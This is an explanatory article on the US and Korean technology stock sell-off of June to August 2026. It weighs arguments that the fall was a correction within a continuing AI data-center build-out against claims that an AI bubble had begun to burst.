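# The technology stock sell-off of July and August 2026 and the dispute over the AI boom

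## What happened to technology shares between June and August 2026

Shares in US technology companies fell sharply in the summer of 2026, after a long rise that depended on spending on artificial intelligence. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index in which technology companies carry most of the weight, fell 9.8% in eight weeks, from a record close of 27,093.90 on June 2 to 24,442.94 on July 29. Chip companies lost about a quarter of their value in less time, and the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell nearly 11% in one day. Prices then recovered quickly, and two other US indexes set records in early August, but technology shares weakened again later that month. About two thirds of the Nasdaq's fall came in July, but the dispute over what it meant continued through August.

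A correction is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. The terms describe the size of a fall, not its cause or what comes next. Corrections are fairly common. According to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (2026), the Nasdaq-100 closed on March 27 more than 11% below its peak of the previous October, its first correction since April 2025. The index reached a new high within ten weeks.

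A bubble is a rise that takes prices well above what future profits can justify, followed by a collapse. Identifying one therefore requires a judgment about future profits, whereas a correction can be identified from prices alone. By August, some analysts saw a correction within a data center build-out that would continue, while others thought a bubble had started to burst. Another explanation was that many traders had bought the same shares with borrowed money and then had to sell at the same time.

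Two indexes with Nasdaq in their names caused some confusion in July. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all of the several thousand stocks on the Nasdaq exchange, while the Nasdaq-100 covers only the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies. "The Nasdaq" on its own usually means the Composite.

### Why AI spending had come to drive the market

Capital spending, the money that companies put into long-lived assets, linked AI to the wider market. For AI, those assets were mainly data centers, the chips inside them and the equipment that powers them. The biggest spenders were the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. In June, ABC News' *AI stock slump raises question if investors are taking profits* (2026) reported that four of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026.

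Spending on that scale becomes revenue for other companies. Nvidia sells the processors, and Micron and Sandisk sell memory and storage, but the orders reached well beyond chipmakers. ABC News' *Wall Street inches to more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026) describes trading on June 2, the day of the Nasdaq's record. Generac rose 5.7% after it agreed to supply backup generators to an unnamed data center operator. Hewlett Packard Enterprise gained 19.5% after reporting a profit that it credited to customers building AI capacity. Marvell, a chip designer, jumped 32.5% because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested it could be the next company worth a trillion dollars.

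The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies, and both Nasdaq indexes give each company a weight that grows with its market value. As the AI companies rose in value, they made up more of each index and pushed it higher. Nvidia alone was worth more than $5 trillion, and by June 23 the technology sector of the S&P 500 had gained nearly 27% in three months. The weighting also meant that a fall in these companies' shares would drag the indexes down. A saver with an ordinary index fund therefore had a large stake in AI spending, whether or not they realized it.

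Share prices at several suppliers had also risen much faster than profits. The usual measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its annual profit per share. The ratio for the S&P 500 was around 25 in late June. Marvell's had risen from about 30 at the start of the year to close to 100, and Sandisk's was 68 after its shares rose more than 700% in under six months. Someone who buys at 100 times earnings is paying almost entirely for profits the company has yet to make. At these companies, much of that future profit depended on a handful of customers raising their budgets every year.

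The stock of one of those customers, Google's parent company Alphabet, fell 3.9% on the day of the record. Alphabet had said that it would sell $80 billion of its own shares to help pay for its investments, which it expected to reach as much as $190 billion in 2026.

### The June peak and the first slump

On June 2, the Nasdaq rose 7.09 points, less than 0.1%, to a record. The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, also closed at records of 7,609.78 and 51,307.79. The S&P 500 had just risen for nine weeks in a row, its longest run since 2023, and analysts were already saying that a slowdown was likely. The Nasdaq-100 reached its own high on June 3, according to *Nasdaq Slips into Correction Territory as Chip Selloff Worsens* (Torres, 2026).

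The first sharp drop came on Monday, June 22. Amazon and Alphabet each fell about 5%. SpaceX, which had joined the stock market ten days earlier and also planned heavy AI spending, fell 16%, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI 'one big bubble'?* (2026). By the afternoon the Nasdaq was down 1.3%. Part of the selling pressure came from a rebalancing of the Nasdaq-100, as Hyerczyk (2026) pointed out in *Nasdaq Index*. The index's managers were adjusting its holdings, and funds that copy the index had to trade to match it on a day when many other investors already wanted to sell.

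On Tuesday the selling moved to chip stocks, starting in Seoul. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, fell 12% each, and heavy selling triggered a trading halt on the Kospi. In New York, Micron lost more than 13% the day before its quarterly results. Sandisk fell 12.2%, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) each fell about 6%, and the Nasdaq fell more than 2%.

No single piece of news explains the drop over those two days. Brock Weimer, a strategist at the brokerage Edward Jones, attributed it to profit-taking after the strong rally since March. This is plausible given the size of the earlier gains. Micron had risen close to 800% in a year, and investors with that much profit need little reason to sell some of their shares. But investors had also begun to seriously question whether the AI spending would pay off. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm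 D.A. Davidson, said the market swung between the belief that AI would make all these companies winners and the belief that it was all a bubble.

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies that trade in the US, set its record in late June, according to Dow Jones' *Nasdaq-100 Is on the Edge of Correction Territory*. The broader Nasdaq had peaked weeks earlier, and Alphabet's shares had slipped as early as June 2. This suggests that investors began to doubt the companies paying for the data centers before they doubted the chip companies that supply them.

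### The slide in chip and memory shares

Chip shares began to falter at the end of June and kept falling in July. Many analysts had expected the decline to be brief, because another round of strong company results was coming and strong results had lifted these shares before. On July 17, *Tech Sector Pullback Gains Momentum* (Kinahan, 2026) described a worldwide decline in chip shares, with investors taking profits and worrying about whether the rally was financially sustainable. The Nasdaq was down more than 2% in early trading that day. During July, the PHLX index's decline passed 20%, which put it in a bear market.

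Good news did not help much. Alphabet reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history in the week before July 28, and its shares then had their worst day of the year, because the company had also raised its planned capital spending to as much as $205 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*, sets this beside an odd feature of the preceding months. Traders had been buying chip shares and selling hyperscalers, on the view that chipmakers were capturing the money that the hyperscalers spent. Ohsung Kwon of the bank Wells Fargo put the correlation between the two groups at –31% in July, the lowest ever. (A figure of –100% would mean that they always moved in opposite directions, and 100% that they always moved together.)

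A negative correlation of that kind steadies an index that holds both groups, because one tends to do better on days when the other does badly. The Nasdaq-100 had lost much of that protection by the last week of July, when chip shares were falling steeply and Microsoft and Alphabet were also weak.

July 28 was the worst day for chip stocks outside the United States. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, had made a very strong stock market debut the day before, and investors feared that a new competitor might push prices down. South Korea's Kospi index closed down nearly 11%, and the Korean market triggered a circuit breaker, an automatic halt in trading after a steep fall, for the eighth time in 2026. 600 WREC's *Nasdaq-100 Dips Into Correction As Global Chip Stocks Plunge* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix shares fell more than 13% and that technology shares fell broadly in Taiwan and Japan.

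The Kospi went through the same boom as the Nasdaq, but a more concentrated one. It had nearly doubled between the start of the year and June 23, largely because of memory chips, and Korean individual investors are known for trading heavily. On July 28 it lost more in one day than the Nasdaq lost over eight weeks. International Business Times' *Tech Stocks Slide As Nasdaq 100 Nears Correction* (2026) quotes analysts at Bespoke Investment Group, who called the slide "one of its fastest-ever bear-market drops". Seoul finishes trading before New York opens, so American investors woke up to news of the Korean losses. On both June 23 and July 28, chip shares fell in Korea first and in the US a few hours later.

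The PHLX index fell as much as 6% during trading that Tuesday, its fourth losing day in a row, and closed 24.5% below its June record. Sandisk had lost more than half its value since its peak in late June. The VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a large fund that holds chip shares, was down more than 17% for July and on course for its worst month since 2022.

Most other US shares rose on July 28. The S&P 500 gained 0.2% and the Dow 1%, which left the Dow within 0.6% of a record set in early July. Luria thought that "the panic appears to be indiscriminate", which may have been true, but only within the AI trade.

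### Which index was in correction, and when

Reports from July 28 and 29 seem to conflict on how far the Nasdaq indexes had fallen. Some say the Nasdaq-100 entered a correction on July 28, while others say it stopped just short. For July 29, some put the Nasdaq Composite 9% below its peak and others 10%.

Reports differ on whether the Nasdaq-100 was in a correction on July 28 because they were published at different times of day. At 1:13 p.m., Torres reported that the index was more than 10% below its high. By 3:45 p.m., when Roytburg's article appeared, the gap had narrowed to 9.7%, and at the close it was 9.4%, by the Dow Jones count. The index was therefore in correction territory for part of the day. On July 29 it fell another 2.1% and finished 11% below its record, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Wall Street closes down sharply after Fed holds rates unchanged* (2026). Corrections are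 usually measured by closing prices, so this one began on July 29.

The Nasdaq Composite fell just short of a correction, strictly defined as a 10% drop, when measured by closing levels. It fell 9.8% from its June peak, from 27,093.90 to 24,442.94, which was 58 points above the 24,384.51 needed for a correction. *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) puts the index 10% below its peak at its lowest point on July 29, which is correct to the nearest whole percent, and calls the fall a correction. ChinaTechNews.com puts the fall at "about 9 per cent". The 58-point difference has very little economic significance, though headlines made much of the threshold.

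The speed of the decline may matter more than what it is called. According to International Business Times, the Nasdaq-100's summer decline lasted roughly 40 trading days, compared with more than 100 for the correction that ended in the spring.

Unlike on July 28, the losses on July 29 spread well beyond technology shares. The Dow lost 2.19%, the Nasdaq 1.74% and the S&P 500 1.52%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank after Fed decision* (2026), so the Nasdaq reached its low on a day when the Dow fell harder. Chip shares did sink again, with Micron down nearly 10% and KLA, which makes chipmaking equipment, down 10.8%. Vertiv, which supplies power and cooling equipment for data centers, dropped 17.26% after its results. But interest rates and oil were hurting all kinds of companies that afternoon, and Fortune's *Dow drops over 1,100 points* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 swung between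 gains and losses in the final hour. About a sixth of the Nasdaq's total decline from its peak came that day, and doubts about AI were not the only cause.

The three indexes diverged much more over the full eight weeks from June 2 to July 29. The Nasdaq lost 9.8% and the S&P 500 lost 3.9%, while the Dow gained 0.6%, even after a bad final day.

### How a 3.2% monthly loss fits a 10% fall

Subhani puts the Nasdaq's July loss at 3.2%, its worst July in 20 years. That is smaller than the index's fall of a tenth from its peak because the two figures cover different periods. The monthly loss runs from the last close of June to the last close of July, while the fall from the peak starts four weeks earlier and ends two trading days sooner, before a strong rebound.

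The Nasdaq ended July at 25,373.85. If it fell 3.2% that month, it ended June at about 26,200. The other closing levels can be calculated from the reported daily changes.

| Date | Nasdaq close | Below the June 2 record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | 27,093.90 | – |
| June 30 | about 26,200 | about 3% |
| July 28 | about 24,880 | 8.2% |
| July 29 | 24,442.94 | 9.8% |
| July 30 | about 25,120 | about 7% |
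| July 31 | 25,373.85 | 6.3% |

The index therefore lost a little over 3% in June and almost 7% more between the start of July and July 29, then rose 3.8% in two days. These changes match both published figures, the fall of nearly 10% from the peak (0.967 × 0.933 = 0.902) and the 3.2% loss for July (0.933 × 1.038 = 0.968). "Worst July in 20 years" compares the month only with other Julys.

### The rebound and the August records

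Technology shares turned upward when Microsoft reported results after the close on July 29 and Amazon followed a day later. Investors liked what both companies said about the profits from their AI spending. The Nasdaq rose by about 2.8% on July 30 and by another 1% on July 31. Amazon's shares rose 15.32% on July 31, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Wall Street portée par Amazon pour clôturer un mois chahuté* (2026).

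The rally was selective. Apple fell 7.35% on the same Friday, after a forecast that investors found too cautious. Sam Stovall of the research firm CFRA called the reaction to technology companies' results extremely polarized, but thought investors still believed in the technology and in its effect on profits for years to come. In two days the Nasdaq recovered about a third of its losses since June 2. It needed to rise another 6.8% from its July 31 close to regain its record.

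The Dow and the S&P 500 had fallen less, and by August 11 both had closed at new records, helped by results from AI-linked companies and hopes of a deal in the Middle East. Investors were still wary. SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on August 4, and its shares fell because of the cost of its AI computing. A week later, Subhani reported that many analysts did not expect the rebound to last. Large investors, including the American hedge funds that had led the rally, had cut their technology holdings at an unprecedented pace in the last week of July, and it was not clear that they would buy back in.

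By mid-August, doubts about AI were again weighing on the Nasdaq. On August 18 the Dow slipped 0.2% to 53,343, according to the German market report *US-Börsen lassen nach* (2026). That was still more than 3% above its July 29 close, so the gap between technology and the rest of the market, which had been plain on July 28, remained.

### Oil, the Federal Reserve and the Texas grid

The war in the Middle East was the oldest of the other pressures on the market. Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, cost about $70 a barrel before the fighting began and $96.00 on June 2. Shares had risen in the spring partly because investors hoped the United States and Iran would agree to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. From then on, the oil price moved with news of the war. It was rising again in mid-July but fell steeply on July 28, which helped the many shares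 that gained that day. On July 29, President Donald Trump said that strikes on Iranian infrastructure would intensify after attacks on US troops, and Brent jumped 7.9% to $90.74.

Oil was still cheaper then than on June 2, when share prices were at their record, so the level of oil prices explains little of what happened to technology shares in between. Sudden jumps in the oil price mattered more because each one revived fears of inflation and therefore of higher interest rates.

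The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, added to that fear the same afternoon. It left its benchmark rate between 3.5% and 3.75%, as almost everyone had expected, but three of the 12 members of its rate-setting committee surprised observers by wanting a rise of a quarter of a percentage point. According to Xinhua, no Fed decision since 2016 had drawn three dissents in the same direction. Inflation had been above the Fed's target for more than five years. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, offered little guidance about the months ahead and said the committee needed to see how markets reacted to events without its commentary.

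Investors were already pricing in a September rate rise before the meeting, according to the bank ING. Most economists expected the Fed to hold rates, and ING agreed but thought the decision would be close. Two days after the meeting, investors still expected a September rise, and the yield on 30-year government bonds had reached its highest level since 2007.

Higher interest rates especially hurt shares whose profits lie far in the future. An investor who can earn 4.5% a year elsewhere should pay about 64 cents today for a dollar of profit due in ten years. At 5%, the same dollar is worth about 61 cents. A company that makes most of its money now loses much less from that change than one trading at 100 times its earnings. Higher rates also raise the cost of borrowing to build data centers, which hyperscalers were increasingly doing. Fear of higher rates would therefore do extra damage to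 companies whose value rested on distant profits and borrowed money, which makes it hard to separate the Fed's decision from the doubts about AI as explanations for July 29.

The last of these pressures was political and directed at AI. On Sunday, August 23, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause in approvals for connecting new data center projects to the state's power grid. He said soaring demand for electricity could threaten the grid's reliability, and that data center companies had brought the backlash on themselves. A data center without a grid connection has to generate its own power or wait, and delays may also postpone orders for chips and equipment. The order was also significant because Abbott is a Republican, and the industry had counted his party as an ally. Wells Fargo's chief equity strategist said the bank was increasingly worried by politicians' hostile talk about data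 centers, which it had long treated as a major risk ahead of November's midterm elections.

### The last week of August

On Monday, August 24, the day after that news, the Nasdaq fell 0.76% and the S&P 500 0.28%, while the Dow rose 0.26%, helped by financial companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Visa. Chip shares led the losses, as they had in July, with Micron down 5.8%, Nvidia 2.9% and Broadcom 2.6%. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI数据中心从宠儿变靶子，芯片股集体下挫等待英伟达和沃什定调* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng, which cites the Texas order and nerves about Nvidia's coming results as causes of the chip selling. The day was mild by July's standards for the index as a whole, which lost less than half the percentage it had lost on July 29.

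Oil prices were no longer hurting shares. They fell that Monday because the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced a sanctions campaign against Iran but imposed no penalties. Trade became a new worry when Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Canadian cars, trucks and parts to 50% from January 1, and Ford shares fell 3.3%.

Investors were mostly waiting for Nvidia's results on Wednesday, August 26, and Warsh's speech on Friday, August 28, at Jackson Hole, the Fed's annual conference in Wyoming. Forecasters expected Nvidia's quarterly revenue to nearly double to $92 billion. Expectations that high would be hard to beat, and 凤凰网 warned that any hint of a shortfall could cause a larger sell-off. A report on consumer prices was also due on Wednesday. Investors hoped Warsh would give the guidance on interest rates that they had not received in July.

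## The case that it was a correction and the build-out would continue

Strategists at Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi all argued in July or August that the fall in technology shares was a setback within a longer rise. They disagreed about which shares would recover and how soon, but most of them expected companies to keep building AI data centers. Subhani similarly argued in Singapore's Straits Times on August 11 that investors had stopped betting that technology shares would simply keep rising, but that it was too early to call the end of the build-out.

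Subhani's main evidence was spending plans. The research firm TrendForce expected nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $886.7 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 90% more than in 2025, and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. Growth would slow to about 47% in 2027, although spending would rise by roughly $400 billion in both years. A typical chipmaker would still sell more in 2027 than in 2026, but investors who had bought shares expecting spending to nearly double again would be disappointed.

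James Ooi, a strategist at the Singapore firm Tiger Brokers, gave a reason to expect chip orders to continue after the first wave of construction. Chips may become obsolete within a few years, but the land, buildings, power supply and cooling around them can serve several generations of hardware. A company that owns a data center therefore has an incentive to keep buying chips for it.

### Mike Wilson's forecast

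Mike Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, told Subhani's readers that the investment case for AI infrastructure would survive the sell-off, with investors favoring "quality" over momentum. Momentum investors buy whatever has recently risen. By quality, Wilson meant steady profits, strong margins and free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending.

Wilson (2026) had made the same argument on July 27, near the bottom of the market. In *A More Selective Stock Market*, he compared the summer with 2021, when investors moved from speculative shares to stronger companies and the S&P 500 kept rising. He thought the index would find support at around 7,000 if investors remained uneasy. That level was 8% below its June 2 close, and by July 29 the index had fallen about half that far.

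A week later, Wilson (2026), in *Quality Matters Again*, repeated his forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 8,000 by the end of the year. He said AI investment had plenty of time left to run, but the "easy money" in the most crowded AI shares might be over. He expected chip shares to bounce for a few weeks and then struggle to lead the market again in 2026. He based this partly on a comparison with the earlier path of silver shares, which is weak evidence about chipmakers. He had made a better argument in July, that profit forecasts for chip companies had already passed their period of fastest improvement.

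Wilson preferred the hyperscalers, which had strong existing businesses and could use AI as well as sell it. On August 11, Wilson (2026) added in *'Show Me the Money,' Market Tells Companies* that they could spend less if investors demanded it. That is reassuring for Microsoft's shareholders but not for Micron's, because Micron's sales depend on the spending. It also makes the build-out less certain, since continued spending would depend partly on shareholders' patience.

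He called the S&P 500's decline a "consolidation", not a correction, and said it could turn into a correction if the yield on ten-year government bonds rose above 5%.

### Other strategists who expected a recovery

On July 17, Tom Lee, cofounder of the research firm Fundstrat, called the sell-off a "rolling correction", which hit parts of the market without bringing down the whole (Ma, 2026, *A massive margin call and ‘push-button liquidity’ have torched stocks*). He thought it was healthy because it reduced speculation, and he expected the AI shares to rebound later in the year. The Nasdaq was then about 6% below its high, and it fell further afterwards.

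By July 28, Micron's shares were 41% below their high. Fundstrat's *Fed not expected to raise rates Wed but QT could resume* (2026) compared Micron with Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet and whose shares twice fell more than 40% between 1994 and 2000. Investors who held Cisco through both falls did very well until March 2000, after which it lost more than 80% of its value. The comparison is therefore useful only if one knows which of Cisco's falls Micron's resembled. Fundstrat also noted that Micron traded at about 5.4 times its expected 2027 earnings. That is cheap if the forecast is right, but memory-chip profits can fall very quickly.

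Stephen Byrd, who leads Morgan Stanley's research on long-term themes, attributed the fall to profit-taking, crowded positions and forced selling. In *Blind Spots in the AI Infrastructure Selloff* (2026), he argued that investors were too worried about weak demand, cheaper AI models and shortages of electricity. The bank had already made this case in a 120-page report on July 27. It also saw no damage to the underlying business, according to *怎么看待AI大回调，大摩120页研报深度解读*, 费's Chinese summary of the report.

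Electricity was the most concrete of these problems. Byrd estimated that US data centers would need about 68 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028, while facilities under construction and contracted grid capacity covered only about 30. He described the obstacles as "delays rather than dead ends" and expected gas turbines, fuel cells and converted industrial sites to close at least part of the gap.

Local opposition was growing too. Ariana Salvatore, Morgan Stanley's head of public policy research, said on the same podcast as Wilson that developers had canceled or delayed an estimated $156 billion of projects in 2025, and almost as much again in the first quarter of 2026. She still expected most projects to go ahead, at a higher cost. Building a data center can take three years or more, so companies have to start well before they need it, and some might start even earlier for fear of tighter rules.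 This is a good reason to expect construction to continue for a while, though any projects that companies bring forward will leave less to build later.

In *TMT rotation, not reckoning*, Gupta and Roberts (2026) of J.P. Morgan Private Bank called the fall "a reset, not a reckoning" and emphasized that money had moved within the stock market rather than out of it. While chip shares slumped, healthcare shares had gained about 9% since late June and financial shares about 5%. Citi's *The De-Rating Investors Should Welcome* (2026) argued more broadly that global share prices reflected more uncertainty than economic conditions justified.

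On August 10, JPMorgan strategist Dubravko Lakos-Bujas raised his year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,800 to 8,000, the same as Wilson's, citing strong profits across the index. SentiSense's *JPMorgan Raises S&P 500 Price Target Amid AI Breakout* (2026) noted that the new target implied a further gain of only about 3%, with the index near 7,760.

### The argument in steps

These strategists put the weight in different places, but their shared argument was roughly this:

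1. The hyperscalers were still raising their spending plans.
2. Company profits were growing.
3. The shares that fell most were those that had risen most.
4. Falls of 10% or more are common during long rises.

They concluded that the fall was a correction, that the build-out would continue and that the market would recover.

J.P. Morgan's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) showed in early August that the largest spenders were still raising their spending plans. But its figures to 2028 are analysts' estimates, and companies can cut their plans much faster than they can finish a data center.

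Actual profits also supported the case. According to Wilson, 87% of S&P 500 companies were beating forecasts, and profits at the median company in the Russell 3000, a much broader US index, were growing by 15%, the fastest rate since 2021. Continued growth was only a forecast, and for the AI suppliers it depended partly on the first step of the argument, because much of what chipmakers earn comes from hyperscalers' spending.

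Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, partly accepted this problem. He called the shift away from the largest companies "a healthy normalization" and saw no bubble in valuations. However, *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also wrote that "there may be an earnings bubble" in technology. In an earnings bubble, share prices look reasonable relative to profits, but the profits are too high to last, so strong earnings would be poor evidence that the shares were fairly priced.

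The best data on the third step come from the index company MSCI, whose *Markets in Focus* (2026) groups AI-related shares by what the companies do. Hardware shares rose about 106% between the start of the year and June 22, then lost around 20% in five weeks, which still left them up about 65% for the year. Data center infrastructure shares gained 92% and then lost 15% over the same periods. Software application shares, which had lagged before June 22, gained 11% in those five weeks.

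MSCI's analysts concluded that investors were leaving a crowded trade rather than losing faith in AI. That is plausible, but a bursting bubble would probably also hit the biggest winners hardest, so the fact that they fell most does not settle the matter. The analysts also argued that worries about capital spending could not explain the sell-off, because hardware companies' sales had grown by 35% and their own capital spending by only 13%. But investors' main worry was whether the cloud companies were spending too much, and MSCI found that cloud computing was the one part of the industry where capital spending had clearly outgrown revenue. If the cloud companies buy less hardware, the hardware companies' sales will suffer however little they spend themselves.

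On the fourth step, Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Technology* (2026) counted four falls of more than 10% in a large US technology fund that had still gained 221% since the start of 2023. Prices always recovered in that period, but a collapse also includes a 10% fall, so a fall of that size doesn't show that prices will recover.

### Why construction could continue while shares fell

Press reports often conflated the prediction that companies would keep building data centers with the prediction that AI shares would recover. Companies could keep building even if the shares did not recover.

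Suppose a chipmaker sells 100 chips in a year for $10 each, and each chip costs $5 to make. Its profit is $500. The next year, data center builders buy 110 chips, but a new competitor has pushed the price down to $7.50. The builders are installing 10% more chips, yet the chipmaker's profit has fallen to $275. If investors still pay the same multiple of its profits, its shares will fall by 45%.

Something like this happened to flash memory makers in late 2022, when shipments fell by only about 5% but prices fell by 20% to 30% and profit margins collapsed. According to 卜's *大摩拆解*, an October article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley itself used this example in a report on the risks to AI spending. The bank warned that suppliers could lose their pricing power even if hyperscalers' spending leveled off rather than fell.

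Shares can also disappoint while profits grow. Marvell traded at close to 100 times its earnings in June. If its profits doubled but investors then paid only 50 times earnings, its share price would be about the same.

For the hyperscalers, the two predictions can conflict. In the last week of July, Microsoft's shares rose 18% and Meta's fell nearly 10%, although both companies had reported strong results. Wilson thought investors were rewarding Microsoft for more careful spending, which would mean that a hyperscaler could lift its share price by building less.

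Lee made both predictions. Wilson expected the build-out to continue and the S&P 500 to rise, but he did not expect chip shares to lead again, so his confidence in AI spending was not a case for buying shares such as Micron. Both targets of 8,000 were for the S&P 500, which could reach that level with chip shares still well below their June highs.

### Doubts about the August rebound

According to Subhani, many of the analysts who doubted the August rebound thought the build-out would continue. These views are compatible, since a correction can have more than one sharp fall.

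In Goldman Sachs' *Three New Stock Themes Are in Focus as the AI Trade Gyrates* (2026), Ben Snider, the bank's chief US equity strategist, said that AI infrastructure shares might face more trouble even if the underlying business was sound. He explained that when prices swing violently, fund managers reduce their holdings to limit risk, and their selling causes more swings. Many managers still believed in AI but found it hard to keep the shares.

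Vincent Lin, who analyzes hedge funds' trading at Goldman Sachs, used the phrase "healthy reset" on July 22. Even so, he said in the bank's *Are Hedge Funds Still Bullish on AI Stocks* that chip shares made up 18% of the funds' net holdings, down from 24% in June but up from 10% at the start of the year. The funds therefore still had plenty to sell. Lin recommended buying AI equipment shares through options that would limit the loss.

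The trading firm Citadel Securities was more confident about the market as a whole. Its *August After the Reset* forecast a slow climb as investors rebuilt their positions, rather than a rapid recovery like the one in the spring. Mark Newton of Fundstrat warned clients against dumping technology shares, but the firm's *Stocks Advance But Has Tech Bottomed* (2026) names health care and financials as his top sectors to own.

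### The banks' interest in the boom

One objection to this case is that the strategists making it have a reason to be optimistic. Banks earn fees when technology companies sell bonds or shares to pay for data centers, and brokers earn money when clients trade. *大摩内部，为 AI 开支“打起来”了* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal Sina, described how Morgan Stanley's stock strategists were recommending shares in July while its investment bankers collected fees for arranging the financing. According to the commentary, the bank's credit team was meanwhile warning about credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow. JPMorgan discloses below Gupta and Roberts' note that it may be an underwriter, adviser or lender to companies the note discusses. Lin's unit serves the hedge funds whose trading he analyzes.

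This is a good reason to discount the banks' forecasts, but it does not explain everything their analysts said. Wilson advised against relying on chip shares, and Oppenheimer raised the possibility of an earnings bubble. Some people outside investment banking were also optimistic. Mandeep Singh of the research service Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios in June (*Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment*) that demand for AI computing was still at least five times supply. He did not think the forces behind the boom had changed much.

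Anyone can also check much of the evidence without trusting a bank, including the hyperscalers' published plans, quarterly results and share prices. It is harder to check Byrd's estimate that AI saves a company about $55 on a workplace task that costs $2 to $5 to run, or Lin's figures on hedge funds, which come from Goldman's client accounts. The price targets deserve the least weight. JPMorgan had raised its S&P 500 target twice in two months, to about 800 points above its March level, and SentiSense observed that Wall Street's targets had been following share prices up all year.

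## The case that a bubble had begun to burst

The best-known critics of the boom that summer were three investors, Michael Burry, Jeremy Grantham and Jim Chanos. All three thought AI shares were far too expensive, but only Burry came close to saying that the collapse had started. Grantham and Chanos issued their warnings in June, before the steepest falls.

Burry, who became famous for betting against US housing loans before the 2008 financial crisis, posted in early July that "the end is nigh" and that the AI story might die "a death by a thousand cuts", of which he had seen a few dozen so far. He argued that the boom was feeding on itself, according to Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn*. Chip shares rose because cloud companies were spending, equipment makers rose because chip companies were expanding, and investors took every new spending plan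 as proof of future demand. When Samsung and SK Hynix announced a $500 billion chip hub in South Korea, chip shares rallied, but Burry called it "the beginning of the end". Montgomery's *The Big Short targets AI* (2026) explains that when all the competitors expand at once, their new factories often open when the market is already oversupplied.

Burry backed this view by shorting stocks, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Around July 1 he disclosed shorts on Nvidia, Micron, Tesla, Caterpillar, the equipment maker Applied Materials and a large chip fund, the iShares Semiconductor ETF. He shorted the fund at $642.80, according to TheStreet Pro. It had fallen to about $506 by July 30, when chip shares rebounded, and he added to his bets that day instead of taking profits, according to Zhitong Finance's *The “big empty head” spreads big on your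 face!* (2026). He also bought options to sell Nvidia shares in December at a little over $100. Nvidia was trading near $215 on August 21, so the shares would have to fall by roughly half for those options to pay out at expiry.

Burry no longer has to file reports of his holdings, so outsiders know only what he discloses, mostly in a paid newsletter. In *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, Burry (2026) told readers that he mostly owned shares, despite his short positions, and that betting against a market was highly risky. He wrongly called the market a sell in August 2023, and it then rose 66%, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has AI valuation concerns*.

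Grantham, a cofounder of the fund manager GMO, said on a podcast on June 25 that AI was in a bubble that would burst within a few years and possibly within days. Herald Business reported that he also called AI one of the greatest ideas of the past several hundred years. He thinks the best ideas produce the biggest bubbles because they attract the most money. Cabili (2026), in *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks*, reported that he told CNBC that US shares were worth 235% of the country's annual output and that the SpaceX listing was the kind of event seen near a market peak. He thought the most expensive AI shares could fall as much as 70%.

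Grantham's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it allows anything from days to years, and he had already warned about US shares in March 2024. He also has a business interest, since he recommended bonds, cash and shares outside the United States, and GMO runs an emerging-market fund that had gained about 70% in a year, as Fortune (2026) noted in May.

Chanos is a short seller known for spotting the problems at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. He called Nvidia's earnings "CapEx boom output", meaning profits that depend on customers continuing to build and could shrink quickly if they cancel orders. *Legendary Short Seller Jim Chanos Issues Dire Prediction* (Moadel, 2026) reports that he was harshest about CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing. Chanos regarded them as equipment-leasing businesses with single-digit returns and thought they should not trade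 at higher multiples than Nvidia. In a July 28 post reproduced in *Jim Chanos* (Kass, 2026), he questioned whether such companies benefited when Nvidia and AMD backed rival data center builders. Moadel does not report any trades by Chanos.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks and has no obvious reason to want chip shares to fall, gave a more cautious warning. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) described companies spending heavily because each expects only a few winners and wants to be one of them. In its model, the industry's combined gain shrinks as spending rises and becomes a loss in the worse scenarios. BIS economists warned that disappointing returns could turn the boom into a long investment bust, but they did not predict when.

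### Overpriced, overbuilt or overrated

These critics made one or more of three claims: that AI shares were overpriced, that companies were building too much capacity, and that AI itself was overrated. Shares can be overpriced even if every data center is full, because investors may have paid for more profit than a full data center can earn. Companies can also build too much capacity for a technology that goes on to change the world, as Grantham says happened with railways. But if AI turned out to be much less useful than its backers believe, the shares would probably be overpriced and much of the capacity unnecessary.

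Burry, Grantham and Chanos said shares were overpriced, and the BIS found that the prices of the largest companies implied profit growth well above recent norms. Burry and Chanos also expected overbuilding. Grantham described it as part of earlier manias, and the BIS treated it as a serious risk.

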